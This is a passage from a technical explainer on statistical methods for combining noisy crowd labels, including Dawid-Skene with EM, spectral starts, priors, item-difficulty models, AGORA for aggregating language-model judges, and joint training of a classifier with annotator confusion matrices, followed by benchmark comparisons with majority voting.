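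If we knew the true labels, the same 100 items would give annotator 1's accuracy with a standard error of only about 2 percentage points. The estimate from agreement is less precise because it divides by $C_{23}$, which is noisy and, since annotators 2 and 3 are both mediocre, close to zero. Even a modest error in $C_{23}$ therefore changes the estimate a lot.

With a larger crowd, we can choose a better pair for the denominator. Suppose the crowd includes two annotators who are each 90% accurate, so their $C$ is 0.64. If we use them in place of annotators 2 and 3, and again move only the denominator by one standard error, the estimates for annotator 1 are 0.93 and 0.98. For each annotator, Zhang and colleagues' one-coin algorithm divides by the statistic for the other pair whose agreement is furthest from chance.

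They prove that this start, followed by at least one round of EM, labels every item correctly with high probability if there are enough annotators and items. The proof assumes that the annotators are better than chance on average and that nobody's accuracy is too close to 0 or 1. The number of items needed rises steeply as the third most informative annotator's accuracy approaches chance, because it depends on the sixth power of the gap between the two. Three good annotators can therefore make it possible to estimate the accuracy of the rest. With enough annotators and items, the error in each estimated accuracy shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, as it would if the true labels were available.

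### Why confusion matrices need triples

With two labels, a full confusion matrix has two unknowns per annotator, the probability of answering "yes" when the true label is "yes" and the probability of answering "yes" when it is "no". The share of items that are truly "yes" is also unknown, so with three annotators there are seven unknowns. The annotators' individual shares of "yes" answers and their three pairwise agreement rates provide only six numbers.

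Adding annotators does not fix this by itself. The table compares two explanations of the same labels, each with three equally good annotators. The first uses the good annotator's matrix from the sentence-pair data:

| | Half of the items are truly "yes" | 60% of the items are truly "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of answering "yes" when the true label is "yes" | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Probability of answering "yes" when the true label is "no" | 0.13 | 0.04 |
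| Items to which a given annotator answers "yes" | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Items to which a given pair both answer "yes" | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Items to which all three answer "yes" | 39.0% | 36.5% |

The two explanations give the same figures for every annotator and every pair of annotators. Any share of true "yes" items between about 41% and 64% would also give these figures, with suitably adjusted matrices. Adding a hundred more annotators of the same kind would not change this range. The explanations differ only in the last row, which is a third-order statistic: it counts combinations of answers from three annotators on the same item.

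With $K$ labels, the probabilities of all the triples form a three-way table:

$$P(l, m, n) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \theta_{1,k,l} \, \theta_{2,k,m} \, \theta_{3,k,n}$$

The sum has one term for each true label, and each term multiplies one row from each annotator's matrix. A three-way table like this one is called a tensor, and recovering the terms is called tensor decomposition. Under mild conditions, a three-way table can be split into such terms in only one way, apart from the order of the labels, whereas a two-way table can usually be split in many ways. According to the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, it is enough for the three confusion matrices to be invertible. This excludes spammers, whose rows are identical, and annotators who treat two categories exactly alike.

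### A spectral start for EM

Zhang and colleagues used this result to build the spectral method from the previous section. The method splits the annotators into three groups and averages the labels within each group, so that each group acts as one annotator. It decomposes the groups' three-way table to estimate an average confusion matrix for each group. It then estimates each person's own matrix by comparing their labels with those of another group, and passes all the matrices to EM.

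Their theorem for the full model requires that every true label occurs, every annotator labels some items, and the groups' matrices are invertible. Within each group, the correct label must be more probable on average than any particular wrong one. For each pair of labels, some annotators must also be able to tell the two apart. With enough annotators and items, one round of EM from this starting point labels every item correctly with high probability.

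The squared error in an estimated row of a person's confusion matrix is inversely proportional to the number of items they have labelled whose true label matches that row. Zhang and his co-authors prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The rows for rare categories, such as the anaesthetists' category 4, are therefore hard for any method to estimate accurately.

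The theorem is less useful for planning a project. The number of items it requires depends on the inverse 13th power of a quantity that measures how far the groups' matrices are from being non-invertible, so halving that quantity multiplies the requirement by 8,192. The paper notes that this part of the bound might be improvable. In its tests on five real data sets, starting EM from the spectral estimate instead of majority voting changed the error rate by about one percentage point or less. Both starts gave 7.12% on the 800 sentence pairs.

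### Learning the matrices from pairs

Any given three annotators have few labelled items in common. If each annotator labels a random tenth of 10,000 items, two annotators share about 100 items, but three share only about 10. With four possible labels, the table of label combinations also has 64 cells for three annotators, compared with 16 for two.

Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, showed that comparing annotators in pairs can be enough if the crowd includes specialists. A specialist for a category uses that label only when it is correct, but may miss many items that belong there. Suppose one anaesthetist puts patients in category 4 only when they belong in it. Those patients are all true category 4 cases, so the share of them that a colleague puts in each category gives the colleague's confusion-matrix row for category 4.

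The method can be used without knowing who the specialists are. When an ordinary annotator uses a label, the items belong to a mixture of true categories, so the colleague's shares on those items are a weighted average of several rows of the colleague's confusion matrix. Plotted as points, these averages lie between the rows, and the specialists' points lie at the corners, which the algorithm finds. Its error bound requires invertible matrices, enough shared items and a near-specialist for every category. One very well-trained annotator can be the near-specialist for all the categories.

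The yes-or-no table shows why specialists help. Raising the assumed share of true "yes" items lowers the implied probability that an annotator wrongly answers "yes", and a probability cannot fall below 0. An annotator who never makes that mistake therefore rules out any share above the true one, and an annotator who never answers "no" to a true "yes" rules out any share below it. If the crowd includes both annotators, only the true share is possible.

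A second algorithm in the 2019 paper doesn't need near-perfect specialists when there are three or more labels, but it needs two separate groups of annotators that each cover every category well. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, called that condition "restrictive" and required only one such group. Their result uses a complete table of pairwise statistics for the whole crowd, including statistics for each annotator paired with an equally accurate twin who makes independent errors.

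Nobody can observe the twin, and many real pairs have no items in common. Ibrahim and Fu fill the gaps through other annotators. In the one-coin model, their calculation amounts to

$$C_{12} = \frac{C_{13}\, C_{24}}{C_{34}}$$

so annotators 1 and 2 need not have labelled any of the same items. The formula for $a_1^2$ is a special case, since $a_1^2$ is the value that $C$ would take for annotator 1 and the twin. The full version replaces these numbers with matrices. Its error falls with the square root of the number of items that each observed pair shares, and it grows when the observed pairs carry little information.

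In 2019, Ibrahim and colleagues compared pair-based and triple-based starts for EM, using machine classifiers as annotators. On a four-category data set called Nursery, EM's error rate was about 3% from either start when every classifier labelled every item. When each classifier labelled each item with probability one half, the error rate was 4.4% from the pair-based start and 37.2% from the triple-based one.

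The theory predicts this, but the gap is suspiciously large. When EM started from the majority-vote labels, it got 66.5% of the items wrong, although only 4.8% of those labels were wrong. EM would not normally move so far from nearly correct labels, so how the program handled missing labels may explain part of the difference. The two spectral starts never differed by more than two percentage points on five data sets labelled by people.

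### How many labels are enough?

Consider first an ideal case in which we know every annotator's accuracy. Gao and colleagues found how fast the error rate of the best possible method falls as the number of annotators $m$ grows. In the one-coin model, when everyone labels every item, it falls like

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{1}{1 - a_j^2}\Big)$$

Each annotator contributes one term to the sum. The term is 0.83 for an annotator with 95% accuracy, 0.22 for 80% and 0.09 for 70%, so by this measure one annotator with 95% accuracy contributes as much as nine or ten with 70%. An annotator with 5% accuracy contributes as much as one with 95%, and a spammer contributes nothing.

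If everyone is 80% accurate and the target error rate is 1%, the expression guarantees that 21 annotators are enough. An exact calculation shows that only 13 are needed. The expression gives a higher number because it describes how quickly the error rate falls in large crowds and leaves out factors that matter in small ones.

Majority voting's error rate also falls exponentially if the annotators are better than chance on average, but more slowly unless they are all equally accurate. For full confusion matrices, the rate depends on the two labels that the crowd as a whole finds hardest to tell apart. Gao and his co-authors also prove that the rate stays the same if sufficiently precise estimates of the matrices replace the known ones. Given enough items, one round of EM from the spectral start achieves this rate.

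Karger and colleagues included the labels needed to learn who is accurate. They summarised a crowd by its collective quality $q$, the mean of $a_j^2$. If 30% of annotators are perfect and the rest are spammers, $q$ is 0.3. If every annotator is 80% accurate, $q$ is 0.36.

Their theorem covers one-coin annotators whose accuracies are independent draws from a distribution with a mean above one half. Each item gets $\ell$ labels and each annotator labels $r$ items, with random assignment and a very large number of items. If $r$ is at least $1 + 1/q$ and there are enough labels per item, their algorithm's average error rate is at most

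$$2 e^{-\ell q / 32}$$

So $(32/q)\log(2/\varepsilon)$ labels per item are enough for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. For the crowd with 30% perfect annotators and a target of 1%, that is 565 labels per item. A method given the spammers' identities would need only 11, because it would have to guess only when all of an item's annotators were spammers. The true requirement lies between these numbers, so the theorem is more useful for predicting how the requirement scales than for deciding how many labels to collect. Halving $q$ doubles the number of labels the algorithm needs, but in the worst case it quadruples the number majority voting needs.

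Estimating annotators' accuracy also requires enough overlap between their labels. Karger and his co-authors found that their algorithm had no advantage over majority voting when $(\ell - 1)(r - 1)q^2$ was below 1, where $\ell$ is the number of labels per item, $r$ is the number of items per annotator, and $q$ is the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over annotators with accuracy $p$. They observed similar behaviour with EM. With three labels per item and five items per annotator, $q$ has to exceed 0.35, and a crowd that is uniformly 80% accurate has a $q$ of only 0.36. With ten labels per item and 20 items per annotator, a $q$ of 0.08 is enough. In a test with 28 people comparing colours, the predicted threshold was about five labels per item, and the algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight.

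Karger and his co-authors show that choosing each new question based on earlier answers reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case, if annotators come and go and the project can't return to the good ones. It can save many more labels with particular crowds. For example, when everyone is either perfect or a spammer, a project can give the same long batch of items to new people until two of them agree on every answer. Two spammers would almost never do so, but the method fails if nobody is perfect.

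Their algorithm alternates between scoring items and scoring annotators, as EM does, but has the advantage of being insensitive to its starting values. But when Zhang and colleagues ran a version of it on the 800 sentence pairs, it mislabelled 39.75% of them, compared with 7.12% for EM. They suggest that real data do not meet the algorithm's idealised assumptions.

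## How do priors and simpler models steady the estimates?

With $K$ possible labels, each annotator's confusion matrix has $K(K-1)$ free numbers, which is two for a yes-or-no task, 20 for a five-point scale and 56 for the eight image categories in LabelMe. An annotator who labelled 20 items, as the median annotator of the sentence pairs did, would supply only one label per free number on a five-point scale, and almost none for the rows for rare categories. Maximum likelihood estimates the numbers from these few labels alone, which is how EM came to estimate that annotator 1 in the five-item example was always right.

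Researchers steady the estimates by adding prior information about annotators or by using a model with fewer numbers to estimate.

### Pseudo-counts

A prior distribution describes which accuracies are plausible before anyone looks at the labels. For a single accuracy $p$, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to $p^a(1-p)^b$. (Textbooks write this as Beta($a+1$, $b+1$).)

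Suppose the E-step gives an annotator fractional counts of $r$ right and $w$ wrong labels. These labels contribute $r \log p + w \log(1-p)$ to the bound that the M-step maximises, and the logarithm of the prior contributes $a \log p + b \log(1-p)$. Both have the same form, so the counts add up:

$$p = \frac{r + a}{r + w + a + b}$$

The prior therefore works like $a$ imaginary right labels and $b$ imaginary wrong ones, which is why $a$ and $b$ are called pseudo-counts. If an annotator has labelled three items, all correctly, maximum likelihood gives an accuracy of 100%. With four right pseudo-counts and one wrong, the estimate is (3 + 4) / (3 + 5), or 87.5%, and the annotator's weight in the vote falls from infinity to log 7, or 1.95. For someone with 300 right labels out of 300, the same pseudo-counts lower the estimate only to 99.7%.

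The same five pseudo-counts per annotator change the five-item example considerably:

| | Maximum likelihood | With pseudo-counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of annotator 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of annotator 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of annotator 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Probability that item 4 is an A | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With pseudo-counts, EM reaches the estimates in the right-hand column from all three starting points, whereas without them it reached a different solution from each. Because most of the imaginary labels are right, the prior also favours these estimates over the version with everyone's accuracy reversed.

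For a full confusion matrix, each row can be given a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two possible answers and sets a number of pseudo-counts for each entry. Suppose an anaesthetist has rated only one category 4 patient, and did so correctly. Without pseudo-counts, the other three entries in the category 4 row are zero. If the same anaesthetist then rates another patient as category 3, the model gives category 4 zero probability for that patient, regardless of the other anaesthetists' ratings. With three pseudo-counts on the correct answer and one on each of the others, the entry for the correct answer becomes 0.57 and the other three become 0.14 each.

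The choice of pseudo-counts matters most when there are few labels. In the five-item example, half of the information about each annotator comes from the pseudo-counts. If a spammer has been right on 10 of 20 yes-or-no items, adding four right pseudo-counts and one wrong gives an estimated accuracy of 56%. Adding 80 right and 20 wrong instead raises the estimate to 75%, which gives the spammer's vote a weight of 1.1 when it should be zero.

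### Averaging over many matrices

EM with pseudo-counts still produces a single best confusion matrix for each annotator and treats it as correct when estimating the true labels. Bayesian classifier combination, which Kim and Ghahramani proposed in 2012, accounts for uncertainty in the matrices. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, it places Dirichlet priors on the class frequencies and the confusion matrices, and estimates their joint distribution given the annotators' labels.

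No simple formula gives that distribution, so the method uses Gibbs sampling, which draws random values for one group of unknowns at a time. It draws a true label for each item, using the probabilities that the Bayes formula gives under the current matrices. It then treats these labels as correct, counts each annotator's answers, adds the pseudo-counts and draws new matrices from the resulting Dirichlet distributions. After many rounds, the share of draws in which an item's label was "yes" estimates the probability of "yes".

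If an annotator has given only three labels, their estimated confusion matrix varies a lot from one posterior draw to the next, which adds uncertainty to the estimated classes of the items they labelled. Sampling takes more computation than EM. Variational methods are faster than sampling, but they replace the exact posterior distribution with a simpler approximation.

### Learning the prior from the crowd

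A project may not know in advance how accurate its annotators are. A hierarchical model estimates the pseudo-counts from the whole crowd, together with each person's accuracy. Suppose the crowd's accuracies have a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, and the prior is worth $m$ labels. If an annotator has $r$ right labels out of $n$, the average of the plausible accuracies is

$$\frac{r + m\mu}{n + m} = \frac{n}{n+m} \cdot \frac{r}{n} + \frac{m}{n+m} \cdot \mu$$

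This estimate is a weighted average of the annotator's own accuracy and the crowd's mean accuracy. The more annotators differ in accuracy, the smaller $m$ should be, because the standard deviation of their accuracies is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(m+1)}$. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, $m$ is about 10. An annotator with 12 right labels out of 20 then gets an estimate of 67%, and one with 120 out of 200 gets 61%.

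The model has to separate real differences in accuracy from luck. If every annotator were 80% accurate and labelled 20 items, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Only variation beyond that is evidence that annotators differ. If there is no extra variation, $m$ becomes very large and everyone's estimate moves to the average. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, note that a hierarchical model also extends to new annotators, who would start from the crowd's distribution.

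Pooling works less well if the crowd consists of careful people and spammers, because the average describes neither group. With the numbers above, a spammer who got 10 of 20 items right would have an estimated accuracy of 60%.

### Fewer numbers per annotator

Simpler models restrict the confusion matrix itself:

| Model | Numbers per annotator with 2 labels | With 5 labels | With 10 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
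| One-coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One accuracy for each true label | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Graded response, for ordered scales | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Full confusion matrix | 2 | 20 | 90 |

The one-coin model needs the least data, but it cannot represent a bias towards one answer. For the annotator who leans towards "no", it gives each answer a weight of 0.38, whereas the full matrix gives "yes" a weight of 0.72 and "no" a weight of 0.26. The full matrix is clearly better with enough labels, but with only a handful, its two weights could easily be further from the truth than the one-coin model's single weight.

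A model with one accuracy for each true label can represent a bias of this kind. It spreads an annotator's errors evenly over the wrong labels, so on a yes-or-no task it is the same as the full matrix. On a longer scale, it can't represent the anaesthetists' tendency to be wrong by only one step.

### Harder and easier items

All of these models treat every item with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, published by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, adds item difficulty to the one-coin model. The name stands for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties". On a yes-or-no task, the probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

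$$\sigma(\alpha_j \delta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability, and $\delta_i$ is a positive number that is larger for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when $\delta_i$ is 2, 88% when it is 1 and 62% when it is 0.25. A spammer has an ability of 0, and an adversarial annotator has a negative ability. Mistakes on hard items lower an annotator's estimated ability less than mistakes on easy ones, which is fairer to someone who happened to get a difficult batch.

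GLAD adds a difficulty parameter for every item, so for the sentence pairs it must estimate 800 difficulties from ten labels each. It also cannot represent a misleading item that most competent people get wrong, because it gives anyone with positive ability a better than even chance of being right, however small $\delta_i$ is.

Han and colleagues subtract difficulty from ability instead. Like Dawid-Skene, their basic model treats true "yes" and true "no" items separately, so each annotator has two abilities. The probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is $\sigma(\alpha_{j,k} - \beta_i)$, where $k$ is the item's true label, $\alpha_{j,k}$ is the annotator's ability on items with that label, and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. If the difficulty exceeds the ability, the annotator is probably wrong.

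### Testing the fit

Han and colleagues tested whether 18 models of this family could have produced two real data sets. In one data set, five dentists had each examined about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. Han's team fitted each model, used it to generate artificial ratings, and compared the number of positive ratings from each dentist and for each X-ray with the real numbers. A p-value close to zero means that the model almost never generates data like the real data.

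| Model | p-value for dentists | p-value for X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability times an item factor, as in GLAD | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| Dawid-Skene with abilities multiplied by an item factor | 0.405 | below 0.001 |
| Dawid-Skene with difficulty subtracted | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| The same, with an item factor as well | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| The same, with guessing as well | 0.120 | 0.01 |

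Dawid-Skene reproduces how often each dentist reported decay but not how the votes were distributed across X-rays. Han and colleagues count the last three models as passing, although only the model with subtracted difficulty has both p-values above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A model that ignores differences in difficulty between items predicts too many split votes. If ten annotators are each 80% accurate on every item, they are all correct on about 11% of items. If they are instead 98% accurate on half of the items and 62% accurate on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but they are all correct on 41% of items. Han and colleagues found this excess of predicted split votes when they modelled Snow and colleagues' language-inference labels. They compared the models by plotting the votes, without reporting p-values, and the models that included difficulty followed the real distribution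 more closely.

The test is strong evidence that items differ in difficulty. With 4,000 X-rays, however, it can detect quite small mismatches, and Han and colleagues did not check the models' labels against known answers. Dawid-Skene could therefore fail the test and still get most of the labels right. The multiplied version of difficulty might have fit better with a looser prior, because the one used kept most item factors between about 0.6 and 1.6.

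### A matrix for every item

Some items attract one particular wrong answer from almost everyone, which a single difficulty number can't describe. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, give each item a matrix of scores $B_i$ to go with each annotator's matrix $A_j$. The probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ on item $i$ when the true label is $k$ is

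$$\frac{\exp(A_{j,k,l} + B_{i,k,l})}{\sum_m \exp(A_{j,k,m} + B_{i,k,m})}$$

They derive this formula from a principle about entropy, a measure of randomness. For any proposed set of true labels, they find the most random model of the annotators that matches the observed counts for every annotator and every item. They then choose the true labels for which this model is least random. Without the item matrices, the model is Dawid-Skene.

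The item matrices add a great many numbers. With four categories, each matrix has 12 free entries, so the anaesthetists' 45 patients would need 540 numbers in addition to those for the anaesthetists, and there are only 315 ratings. Fitting the counts exactly would mean fitting chance fluctuations. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow the model's counts to differ from the observed ones, at a cost that grows with the square of the difference. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the objective that the model maximises:

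$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_{j,k,l} A_{j,k,l}^2 + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{i,k,l} B_{i,k,l}^2$$

The penalty pulls every score towards zero. If all the scores were zero, every answer would be equally probable, so with little data this model treats an annotator almost as a spammer. Pseudo-counts placed mostly on correct answers instead pull the estimate towards a competent annotator. Squared penalties also shrink all the scores without setting them exactly to zero, unlike the sparsity penalties in a later section.

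Zhou and colleagues add a further term that rewards uncertainty about the true labels, so that the method gives probabilities for each item instead of a single definite label. A project can then send the uncertain items to an expert.

### Ordered scales and AGORA

The order of the labels on a rating scale is useful information, because someone who gives good summaries a 5 will rarely give them a 1. A confusion matrix doesn't encode this order, so the pattern has to be estimated separately from the data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order to combine ratings from language models that judge other systems' output. It is based on the graded-response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969 for scoring tests.

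In this model, each item has a quality $\theta$, which can be any number. On a scale from 0 to $K-1$, the probability that a judge gives a rating of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y \geq k \mid \theta) = \sigma(\alpha\theta - \beta_k), \qquad k = 1, \ldots, K-1$$

The discrimination $\alpha$ measures how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality, and the thresholds $\beta_k$ describe how strict the judge is. For example, on a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 and 1, a judge with a discrimination of 2 gives the top rating 73% of the time to an item with a quality of 1 and 5% of the time to an item with a quality of −1. For a judge with a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 31% and 23%, so a top rating from that judge is weak evidence of the item's quality.

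Each judge has one discrimination and $K-1$ thresholds, or $K$ parameters in total. AGORA fits them with EM, but its E-step estimates a distribution over each item's possible qualities instead of the probability of each label. An item's score is its average quality under that distribution. A judge's influence on the score is roughly proportional to the square of the judge's discrimination, so a judge who rates at random has almost no influence.

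Judges often rate the same item on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, which tend to go together. AGORA estimates the correlations between the criteria, so a rating for coherence also provides some evidence about relevance. It steadies these correlations by adding imaginary items on which the criteria are unrelated (five if there are four criteria). It also penalises very large discriminations, because the estimate would otherwise become infinite for a judge who appeared perfectly consistent.

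#### How many items does it save?

Ahn measures a method's accuracy by the squared correlation between its scores and the true qualities. The best possible accuracy comes from knowing every judge's parameters. A method that estimates them from $N$ items falls short of this by about $\kappa/N$, where the constant $\kappa$ depends on the model and the judges. A simple average estimates no parameters, but if judges differ in reliability, it falls short by a fixed amount, however large $N$ is.

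The theorem about Dawid-Skene covers a variant called AGORA-K, in which quality takes only $K$ evenly spaced values. Both models are then correct, and AGORA-K is a special case of Dawid-Skene with fewer free parameters. Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene's constant is never smaller than AGORA-K's. The constants are equal with two labels, because both models then use two parameters per judge. Dawid-Skene's constant is larger for almost all parameter values when there are three to ten labels.

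The theorem does not establish how much larger Dawid-Skene's constant is, so Ahn calculated the constants for one set of five judges. They were 2.35 for AGORA-K and 8.37 for Dawid-Skene on a three-point scale, and 3.81 and 45.7 on a five-point scale. Here, Dawid-Skene needs about 12 times as many items as AGORA-K to reach the same accuracy on the five-point scale. With 2,000 simulated items, the losses were about 0.02 for Dawid-Skene and 0.002 for AGORA-K, so the difference was small in absolute terms. On a ten-point scale, Dawid-Skene's constant is about 690,000, but this figure applies to data sets so large that even very rare kinds of error have appeared, and it is a poor guide to a project with a few thousand items.

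#### Results on three benchmarks

Ahn tested AGORA on three sets of texts that people had already rated. SummEval has 1,600 news summaries, Topical-Chat has 360 replies from conversations, and WMT22 has 19,725 English-to-German translations. The judges were ten language models, from which Ahn drew 100 random groups of five. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings, first with 50 items and then with the full set:

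| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest rating | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA, each criterion separately | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
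| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, AGORA beats Dawid-Skene by about 0.03 on every benchmark, and Dawid-Skene does worse than the plain mean, as we would expect from the parameter count. On the full sets, AGORA's lead is between 0.001 and 0.012. Most of that lead comes from combining criteria, which Dawid-Skene does not do. When AGORA treats each criterion separately, its lead is at most 0.003.

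Ahn's version of Dawid-Skene uses maximum likelihood without a prior. Pseudo-counts might have narrowed the gap between it and AGORA at 50 items, so the experiment does not show how much of AGORA's advantage comes from the ordered scale. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five ratings is also a strong alternative. It needs no estimation, and AGORA beats it by about 0.01 with 50 items.

### Training a classifier at the same time

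The methods so far use only the labels. When the purpose of labelling is to train a classifier, the items themselves can help, because similar images probably have the same true label.

The simplest approach estimates the true labels and then trains a classifier on them. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, training on the probability of each label recovered the correct classifier more accurately than training on the most probable label.

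Other methods train the classifier and estimate the confusion matrices together. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the classifier's probability that item $x_i$ has true label $k$. The probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ is then

$$\sum_k f_k(x_i)\, \theta_{j,k,l}$$

EM can fit this model, using the classifier's prediction for each item in place of the class frequencies, but the classifier then needs more training in every M-step. A simpler method treats the confusion matrices as an extra layer of the neural network and trains them together with the classifier to make the observed labels more probable. This can work with a single label per item, because the classifier shares information between similar items that different people labelled.

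But the labels alone may not determine how to divide the errors between the classifier and the annotators. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time on both labels of a yes-or-no task. The labels are consistent with a perfect classifier and an annotator who is right 80% of the time. They are also consistent with a classifier that has learned to mislabel 10% of items and an annotator who is right 87.5% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. At the extreme, the classifier could reproduce all the annotator's errors, and the annotator would appear perfect.

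#### The trace penalty

In this example, the correct explanation is the one with the least accurate annotator. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, use this to choose between explanations. They add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_j \sum_k \theta_{j,k,k}$$

The inner sum, called the trace of the matrix, adds up the annotator's probabilities of answering correctly. Minimising the loss therefore favours estimates that make the annotators as unreliable as the labels allow.

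The argument for the penalty is short. Let $P_{k,m}$ be the probability that the classifier chooses $m$ when the true label is $k$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the annotator's estimated matrix. If the model matches the annotator's labels, then

$$\theta_{k,k} = \sum_m P_{k,m}\, \hat\theta_{m,k} \;\leq\; \hat\theta_{k,k}$$

The sum is a weighted average of the estimated probabilities of answering $k$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. That is $\hat\theta_{k,k}$ if the annotator is most likely to answer $k$ when the classifier's label is $k$. Errors in the classifier can therefore only make an annotator look better than they are, and the trace is smallest when the classifier is right.

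With several annotators, the condition applies to the average of their matrices. For every label $k$, annotators must on average be more likely to answer $k$ when it is correct than when any other particular label is correct. Tanno and colleagues prove that minimising the trace then recovers the true matrices. On a yes-or-no task, the average annotator need only be better than a spammer, so some individuals can be adversarial. The proof also assumes that the model matches each annotator's label probabilities exactly, which would take unlimited data, and that errors depend only on the true label.

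They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with four simulated annotators who were right 45% of the time on average. When all four labelled every image, the classifier's accuracy was 81.2% with the penalty and 80.3% without it. With one label per image, the figures were 77.7% and 76.3%. An ordinary classifier that did not model the annotators reached 52.3% with four labels per image and 36.0% with one. Most of the improvement came from modelling the annotators, although the penalty roughly halved the error in the estimated matrices when every image had four labels. In a separate test on handwritten digits, accuracy fell steeply once the average matrix no longer met the condition in the proof.

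Tanno and colleagues also applied the method to heart ultrasound images labelled by six sonographers and two non-experts. The estimated matrices clearly separated the experts from the non-experts. They checked the results on images where three more experienced sonographers had agreed, so the test probably left out many of the hardest cases.

#### Volume penalties

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, criticise the trace penalty's guarantee for needing unlimited data and a favourable average matrix. They prove that joint training can approximately recover the matrices from finite data without any penalty, if every category has a near-specialist annotator and at least one almost unmistakable item. The result does not require conditional independence, because the training loss treats each label separately and does not use correlations between annotators'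 answers to the same item.

When there are no specialists, one method adds a penalty that encourages the classifier's predictions to be spread out. A classifier that has learned some of the annotators' errors makes less definite predictions. On a yes-or-no task, it might give clear "yes" items a probability of 0.9 and clear "no" items 0.1, instead of 1 and 0. The determinant of a matrix built from the predictions measures the volume they span. For one clear item of each kind, it is 0.64 for the less definite predictions and 1 for the definite ones. Among the solutions that fit the labels equally well, the penalty selects the one with the largest volume. With unlimited data and sufficiently varied items, this solution is correct up to the order of the labels, provided that the annotators' matrices together distinguish all the categories.

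A second version applies the same idea to the annotators' matrices, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it when there are many annotators but few items. On LabelMe, the classifier labelled 80.4% of test images correctly without a penalty, 80.9% with the trace penalty and 85.9% with the penalty on predictions. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, a similar method with no penalty did slightly better than either penalised version. The 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues lists 87.4% for that method, 87.2% with the penalty on predictions and 86.6% with the trace penalty.

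## How much better than majority voting is it in practice?

On most data sets labelled by people, Dawid-Skene is between zero and seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Researchers measure this on items that experts have also labelled, and use the experts' answers only to score the results.

The main comparisons date from 2008 to 2019. In the earliest, Snow and colleagues weighted each annotator's votes using accuracy measured against expert labels. Weighting added about four points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 points on a second task, deciding which of two events in a text happened first.

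Later comparisons ran the models without giving them the correct labels. Paun and colleagues tested six models on the four data sets in the first four rows of this table. The other rows come from a 2017 benchmark of 17 methods. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) later reused the benchmark's code.

| Task | Possible labels | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Majority voting | Dawid-Skene |
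| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of "president" | 3 | 10 | 52 | 99% | 99% |
| Order of events | 2 | 10 | 61 | 94% | 94% |
| Sentence pairs | 2 | 10 | 49 | 90% | 92% |
| Phrase types | 4 | 7 | 147 | 88% | 94% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 2 | 20 | 235 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Matching products | 2 | 3 | 142 | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Relevance of documents | 4 | 5 | 129 | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| Adult content of websites | 4 | 8 | 112 | 36.0% | 36.1% |

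(The label counts are averages.)

Dawid-Skene never does worse than majority voting here, and it can make far fewer errors. On the tweets, it makes 40 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 67 for majority voting.

The phrase types come from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide, for example, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned. Some players choose "new" almost every time. Majority voting correctly labels an average of 63% of the phrases in each category, compared with 87% for Dawid-Skene, so much of the improvement is on the rarer categories.

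The website result looks suspicious. All the methods were right on about 36% of sites, and their accuracy stopped improving after five labels per site, although the average annotator was right 65% of the time. That average counts every annotator equally, so a few inaccurate annotators who labelled many sites could explain part of the gap. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. Either way, this row is weak evidence about which method is better.

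### Nineteen data sets

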